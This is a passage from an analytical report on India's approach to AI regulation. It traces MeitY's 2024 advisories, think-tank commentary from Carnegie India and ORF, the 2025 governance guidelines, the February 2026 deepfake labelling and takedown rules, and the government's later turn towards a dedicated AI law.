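Mohanty and Sahu's study for Carnegie India helps explain why a ministry known for favouring a light touch issued such an order. They held discussions over several months and anonymously interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. Their account of who was behind the March advisory comes from one official, and the study is not a survey, but it gives examples of divisions within government. A second official involved in AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks, and a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention".

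Most of the companies feared that strict rules would stifle innovation, but they generally favoured self-regulation backed by specific rules, guidelines and advisories for high-risk uses. Industry could therefore accept advisories in general and still object strongly to this one. A start-up founder argued that India's advantage lies in applications built on existing models, and that any duties on the companies deploying them should take this into account. The 1 March text did not do so, since it made no distinction between the developer of a model and a small firm reselling access to it.

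Activists and academics trusted self-regulation less. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies. Yet most civil society representatives also opposed a comprehensive AI law for now, and one academic wanted "more guidelines, less hard-coded legislation". An activist thought the government's own use of AI needed the most urgent attention. Neither advisory addressed this, because both were directed at companies.

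Mohanty and Sahu thought advisories were appropriate where existing law already covers a risk and companies need to know how it applies. By that standard, the December 2023 letter was a reasonable use of an advisory, but the permission clause was not.

### What ORF authors wrote

ORF published little on the advisories while they were news. The only item from March or April 2024 under the tag "AI regulation" on its website is a Marathi version of an article about the European Union's AI Act. The tag is not a full index, so ORF may have published something elsewhere. Mihir Sharma responded within days in *India's AI regulators need scalpels, not hammers*, calling the episode an "entirely avoidable fracas". He was a senior fellow at ORF but wrote as a newspaper columnist.

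*Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* (Nandi and Yadav 2024), an ORF paper on India's AI industry published in May, covered the advisories in two short, neutral passages. Nandi and Yadav wrote that MeitY had told "Big Tech companies" to seek permission and later dropped the requirement. This account is closer to Chandrasekhar's version of the advisory than to its text. They took the revised advisory as a sign that the government meant to develop guardrails, but did not discuss whether MeitY had the power to issue it. They recommended standards for managing trust, risk and security that would make compliance easier. They also called India's approach to regulating AI "deliberative", which is odd because two months earlier the ministry had imposed a permission requirement without consultation and withdrawn it a fortnight later.

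Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler (2024), in *'Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect'*, an ORF report from the same month, were more critical. They called the episode an "avoidable embarrassment" and criticised the procedure, saying the government should put draft regulations through several rounds of review with outside groups, even when short of time. Elsewhere they argue that ethical principles achieve little without precise legislation, and they suggest selective beta testing combined with limited liability for the companies that make and market AI.

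*'Moving Horizons'* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024), co-written by ORF's president, Samir Saran, and published in June, proposed a framework for regulating AI but did not discuss the advisories. It recommended testing AI products in stages modelled on Covid-19 vaccine trials: a controlled trial, then a test across a population, and only then commercial release. It also proposed that regulators be able to escalate from self-regulation to shutting a system down. These proposals come closer to the aim of the 1 March advisory than anything else ORF authors published that year, and a compulsory version would be stricter than the advisory. The main difference is that Saran and colleagues wanted regulators to develop standards and expertise first, whereas MeitY had asked companies to apply for permission before either was in place.

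The harshest judgement in an ORF publication came in November, when Batra wrote of "ill-conceived and sweeping demands" that risked stifling innovation and adding bureaucracy. He also argued that reactive, non-binding advisories breed mistrust between government and business. But he still saw a role for government, and in the same paper he called for a framework that assigns responsibility and liability according to each company's role. Such a framework would have settled what the Pune firm and its supplier each owed the firm's users, which neither advisory had done.

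## From voluntary guidelines towards an AI law, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 ORF published *India's AI Imperative* (Nandi, Chandola and Sarma, 2025), a volume of essays by its experts on India's prospects in AI, covering subjects from computing power to farming. Two of the essays discuss regulation at some length. Both call for a central AI authority, which India does not have, but they differ on what it should enforce.

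### The case for a central authority

In their chapter on governance, Anulekha Nandi, Basu Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty observed that Indian policy had swung between "hands-off" and interventionist. They wanted a stable approach with a central body to "ensure, assess, and enforce regulatory compliance and adjudication", and cited Spain, one of the first countries to set up an AI supervisory agency. A body that enforces rules and decides disputes needs powers from Parliament, as ORF's commentators had argued in 2022 about a much smaller body, the committee for users' appeals against platforms.

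Nandi and colleagues left the content of the rules more open. They noted that the European Union (EU) regulates AI across all sectors, while China regulates particular technologies such as recommendation engines. They warned that under a risk-based law, regulators may interpret the same risk differently. They still favoured "responsive and risk-based regulation" with a pyramid of support and sanctions, much as Saran, Nandi and Patil had in 2024. In this model, a regulator first helps and persuades companies, and penalises them only if persuasion fails. Most companies would never reach the penalty stage, so the regime could feel light in practice, but persuasion works partly because the regulator has the legal power to impose penalties.

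Shairee Malhotra, of ORF's Strategic Studies Programme, wanted India to set up a dedicated authority like the EU's AI Office, but not to copy all the EU's rules. She thought a single authority would make oversight easier than dividing the work among MeitY, the telecom regulator and NITI Aayog, the government's think tank. She leaned towards flexible, "liberal" rules that varied by sector. She considered the EU AI Act's sorting of systems into four levels of risk subjective, and feared that over-regulation would stifle Indian start-ups. But she also worried that AI would replace Indian workers, which is an argument for stricter rules.

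One authority and separate rules for each sector can coexist if the authority coordinates while the central bank and other regulators write the rules for their own industries. Malhotra did not specify such a division.

### Audits, liability and compulsory compliance

The fullest ORF argument of the year appeared in September in *AI Governance in India*, a brief by Nandi (2025) for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. By then the government had published only a January draft of its AI guidelines, which proposed relying on existing laws and using technical tools to detect problems and check compliance at scale.

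Nandi described Indian policy as "a mix of deliberative and reactive policies". The deliberative part began with the National Strategy for AI in 2018 and continued through several expert committees and working groups, whose findings shaped the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for funding computing power, datasets and Indian models. The reactive part included MeitY's letter of December 2023, which followed deepfakes of female celebrities. Nandi thought India had avoided both a rush to regulate and "unbridled innovation", so her description was not mainly a criticism. But she mentioned only the revised March 2024 advisory, with its notices and labels, and left out the clearest example of a reactive policy, the permission requirement that MeitY had dropped.

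She accepted the plan to use existing laws, provided the government adapted them to AI. Her main complaint was that the drafters had overlooked the "professionalization" of AI governance. Technical checks carry little weight unless the people performing them know how to do so, have a standard to apply, and someone is accountable for bad checks. She therefore called for standards for auditing and risk management, a definition of auditors' legal liability, and "mandated" compliance systems that vary with a company's size and capacity.

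The standards could stay voluntary. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, an Indian government body, issued a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems in 2023. Nandi wanted to combine it with international standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, and make it part of ordinary audits. Companies might adopt such standards to reassure customers, and the government could require them in its own contracts without a new law.

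Liability for auditors is harder to leave to the market. A company that pays for a careless audit can sue under its contract, but someone denied a loan because of a faulty lending model has no contract with the auditor. A court might or might not find that the auditor owed that person a duty of care. Legislation could settle the question, as India's Companies Act does for financial auditors. Such a law would work better once the standards exist, because courts need a way to judge whether an AI audit was competent.

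Mandatory compliance needs legal force. As with licensing, regulators could impose it on part of the industry under their present powers, but covering every developer would require an Act of Parliament. The Reserve Bank of India and the securities regulator, which have both been studying AI in finance, could start with the firms they supervise. Nandi did not choose between these routes, though her support for existing law suggests that she hoped to avoid a single overarching statute.

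Scaling duties to size would help reduce the burden on start-ups, which was a problem with the 2023 roundtable's licensing proposal. Its weakness is that a company of ten people can sell software that reads cancer scans. A sensible version would reduce that company's paperwork without lowering the safety standard. Nandi wants to assign responsibility by the "extent and nature" of each actor's involvement, which would allow this.

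### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the final guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee that the ministry had formed in July drafted them, according to the Press Information Bureau. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out seven principles, which the ministry calls sutras: trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most would suit almost any country's AI policy, except "innovation over restraint", which ranks one aim above another.

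The committee proposed a group of ministries and agencies to coordinate policy, advised by an expert committee. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had already set up, would do research, draft standards and test systems. IAPP reported that the government created the coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, in April 2026. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) describes the group's job as assessing risks, finding gaps in regulation, considering whether laws need amending and issuing guidelines to keep companies accountable. Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty had recommended an enforcement body, but the group has no statute of its own under which to fine anyone.

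The guidelines create no binding duties for companies. They encourage companies to adopt internal principles, make joint pledges, follow technical standards and certify themselves. Self-certification is almost the opposite of an audit by an outsider who is liable for mistakes.

The government gave two main reasons. The first was that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime already applied to AI. According to a press report on Singit's website, the committee wrote that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", but added that the authorities had to enforce existing laws. The second was innovation. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) records that S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, stressed that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation. Mohanty, one of the lead authors, who had also co-written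 the 2024 Carnegie India study, told DW that India favoured "self-regulation and voluntary measures" where the EU had imposed strict obligations.

Critics objected to this approach. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, doubted that a framework so reliant on industry self-regulation deserved to be called regulation. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, in Tech Policy Press, praised the principles but warned that "innovation over restraint" could weaken the safeguards meant to put them into effect. The Wire carried the digital-rights objection that even high-risk uses of AI by the state, such as in welfare and policing, faced no enforceable duties. The Internet Freedom Foundation and others had asked for such duties during the consultation.

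The government's reliance on existing law is most convincing for harms such as fraud, which is a crime whatever software the fraudster uses, and much less convincing for harms caused by the state's own systems. A family that loses its food ration because of an algorithm can go to court afterwards, but the guidelines do not require the department to test the algorithm before using it, and the data protection Act has broad exemptions for government. This gap may soon matter more because ministries, according to IAPP, sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI after an international summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

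### The February 2026 rules on synthetic media

MeitY took a different approach to deepfakes. On 10 February 2026 it amended the IT Rules to cover AI-generated media, effective 20 February. CMS calls the amendments India's first binding obligations specific to AI. They have a firmer legal footing than the 2024 advisories because MeitY issued them as rules under the IT Act, not as letters to companies.

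The amendments define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears authentic. People must also be likely to mistake it for a real person or event, according to *New deepfake rules tighten platform liability* (Padmanabhan, 2026). The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) lists the exclusions: routine editing, accessibility improvements, and educational or design work in good faith. The definition therefore covers a cloned recording of a politician's voice but not a photograph with corrected colours. It also leaves out text, including false answers written by a chatbot, although the March 2024 advisory had asked for metadata on text as well.

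Intermediaries that help users make synthetic media must label it and attach metadata or another technical marker showing where it came from. The largest social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Some material, such as forged documents and sexual images of people who did not consent, is forbidden even with a label. MeitY proposed in its 2025 draft that a label fill at least 10 per cent of an image, but it dropped the minimum from the final rules, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes.

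These duties apply only to intermediaries, and the IT Act still does not make clear whether a company offering an image generator is one.

The change with the widest reach cuts the time platforms have to remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes the deadline as covering flagged unlawful content in general, so it applies to an ordinary written post as well as to a deepfake. The firm also notes shorter deadlines for handling users' complaints and a duty to proactively detect prohibited synthetic material.

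There is a good case for speed, because a fake video of a candidate can reach millions of voters in an afternoon and a correction the next day does not help much. Since the order comes from a court or an authority, the platform does not have to decide whether the material is illegal. But a small company would need staff on call all night, and three hours leaves almost no time to question an order that is mistaken or too broad, so most platforms will comply.

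The lawyers Padmanabhan interviewed were also concerned about intent. The definition depends on how real something looks, and a good parody of a minister may look entirely real. A label would tell viewers that the video is synthetic, but an automated filter cannot reliably tell satire from deception, and a platform risks its safe harbour only if it mistakes deception for satire. The lawyers added that the amendments do not create a separate offence of making a deepfake, so much of the pressure falls on the platform rather than the person who made the video.

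In 2022, Ajaykumar and colleagues objected to proactive surveillance and a 72-hour limit. Their objections apply with more force to a filtering duty and a three-hour limit. This doesn't mean they oppose the 2026 rules, because deepfakes have become far more convincing since 2022 and they may reasonably have changed their minds.

MeitY has since proposed stricter labelling rules. According to The Pioneer, a label would have to stay clearly visible throughout a video. Clips cut from the middle of a longer video would then keep the label, which they lose if it appears only in the opening seconds. The rule would not stop people from cropping the label out, and it would irritate film-makers, who could have to display a notice throughout a scene because one background is synthetic.

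### ORF's advice before the summit

*Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) collected ORF's views on AI for the February summit. It drew its recommendations from 22 events that ORF held in India and abroad between August 2025 and January 2026. The Ministry of External Affairs was a partner in two of them and the Reliance Foundation in another two. As with the 2023 roundtable, the authors' opinions are often hard to separate from those of the participants.

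Their first recommendation is that governments aim for trust and resilience "rather than relying solely on static compliance frameworks". They argue that there is no universal standard for AI safety and that overly prescriptive rules create needless barriers. They prefer frameworks adapted to each use, along with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Speakers in Barcelona and Johannesburg also warned against copying another country's rules wholesale and wanted regulators to consider what small firms can manage.

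That last point resembles Nandi's, except that she insists the duties be mandatory. The word "solely" leaves room for some compulsory rules, and Yadav and colleagues, though wary of fixed rules for AI systems, ask for them on data. They say that without regulatory intervention, countries in the Global South could become mere suppliers of data for models built elsewhere. They also want data protection laws to specify what consent a company needs before it trains a model on personal data.

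It is hard to trace how ORF authors reacted to the final guidelines, the February rules and the plans for a separate law. Nandi, who wrote more on the subject than most of her colleagues, has since left, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Anulekha Nandi*. Her 2025 proposals are relevant to an AI law, but she made them before the government said it wanted one.

### The turn towards legislation

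Parliament was the first to press for a law. In March 2026 the standing committee that oversees MeitY completed a report calling for comprehensive AI legislation, according to Khaitan & Co. In June the MeitY minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the news agency PTI that the IT Act predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework.

Krishnan went further on 3 July. He said existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Eight months earlier he had defended the decision to avoid prescriptive rules, but had also said the government would legislate if the need arose, so his judgement of the risks had changed more than his principles. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported the statement in the context of disinformation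 and cyber threats. Krishnan gave no date, since officials can draft a bill but do not decide when it goes to Parliament.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). "Techno-legal" means using technical tools alongside legal rules, and Vaishnaw argued that legislation alone could not govern AI. In IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety "the most important point" and said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks.

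That last remark could mean that companies are responsible for policing themselves, which would make the new framework much like the guidelines, or that they are liable when their systems cause harm, which would be a large change. Even with technical tools such as watermarks, which can help identify deepfakes, somebody still has to decide whether companies must use them and what happens to those that refuse.

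Vaishnaw was more explicit on 23 October, when he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Other parts of the government were still working with guidelines. A week later the telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom systems. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) presents them as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

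There is no draft law to read, so commentators have argued about what one should contain. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's mistakes and hold the state to the same standard as business. Malhotra had been more doubtful about the EU's risk categories. Holding the state to the same standard would answer the strongest complaint about the 2025 guidelines, but it would require ministers to restrict their own departments.

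No paper appeared that month. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption. New capabilities are a good reason to revise a chapter on the most powerful models, but a weaker reason to postpone questions such as who audits an AI system and who pays when it causes harm. Nandi had raised those questions more than a year earlier, and they depend little on the latest model.
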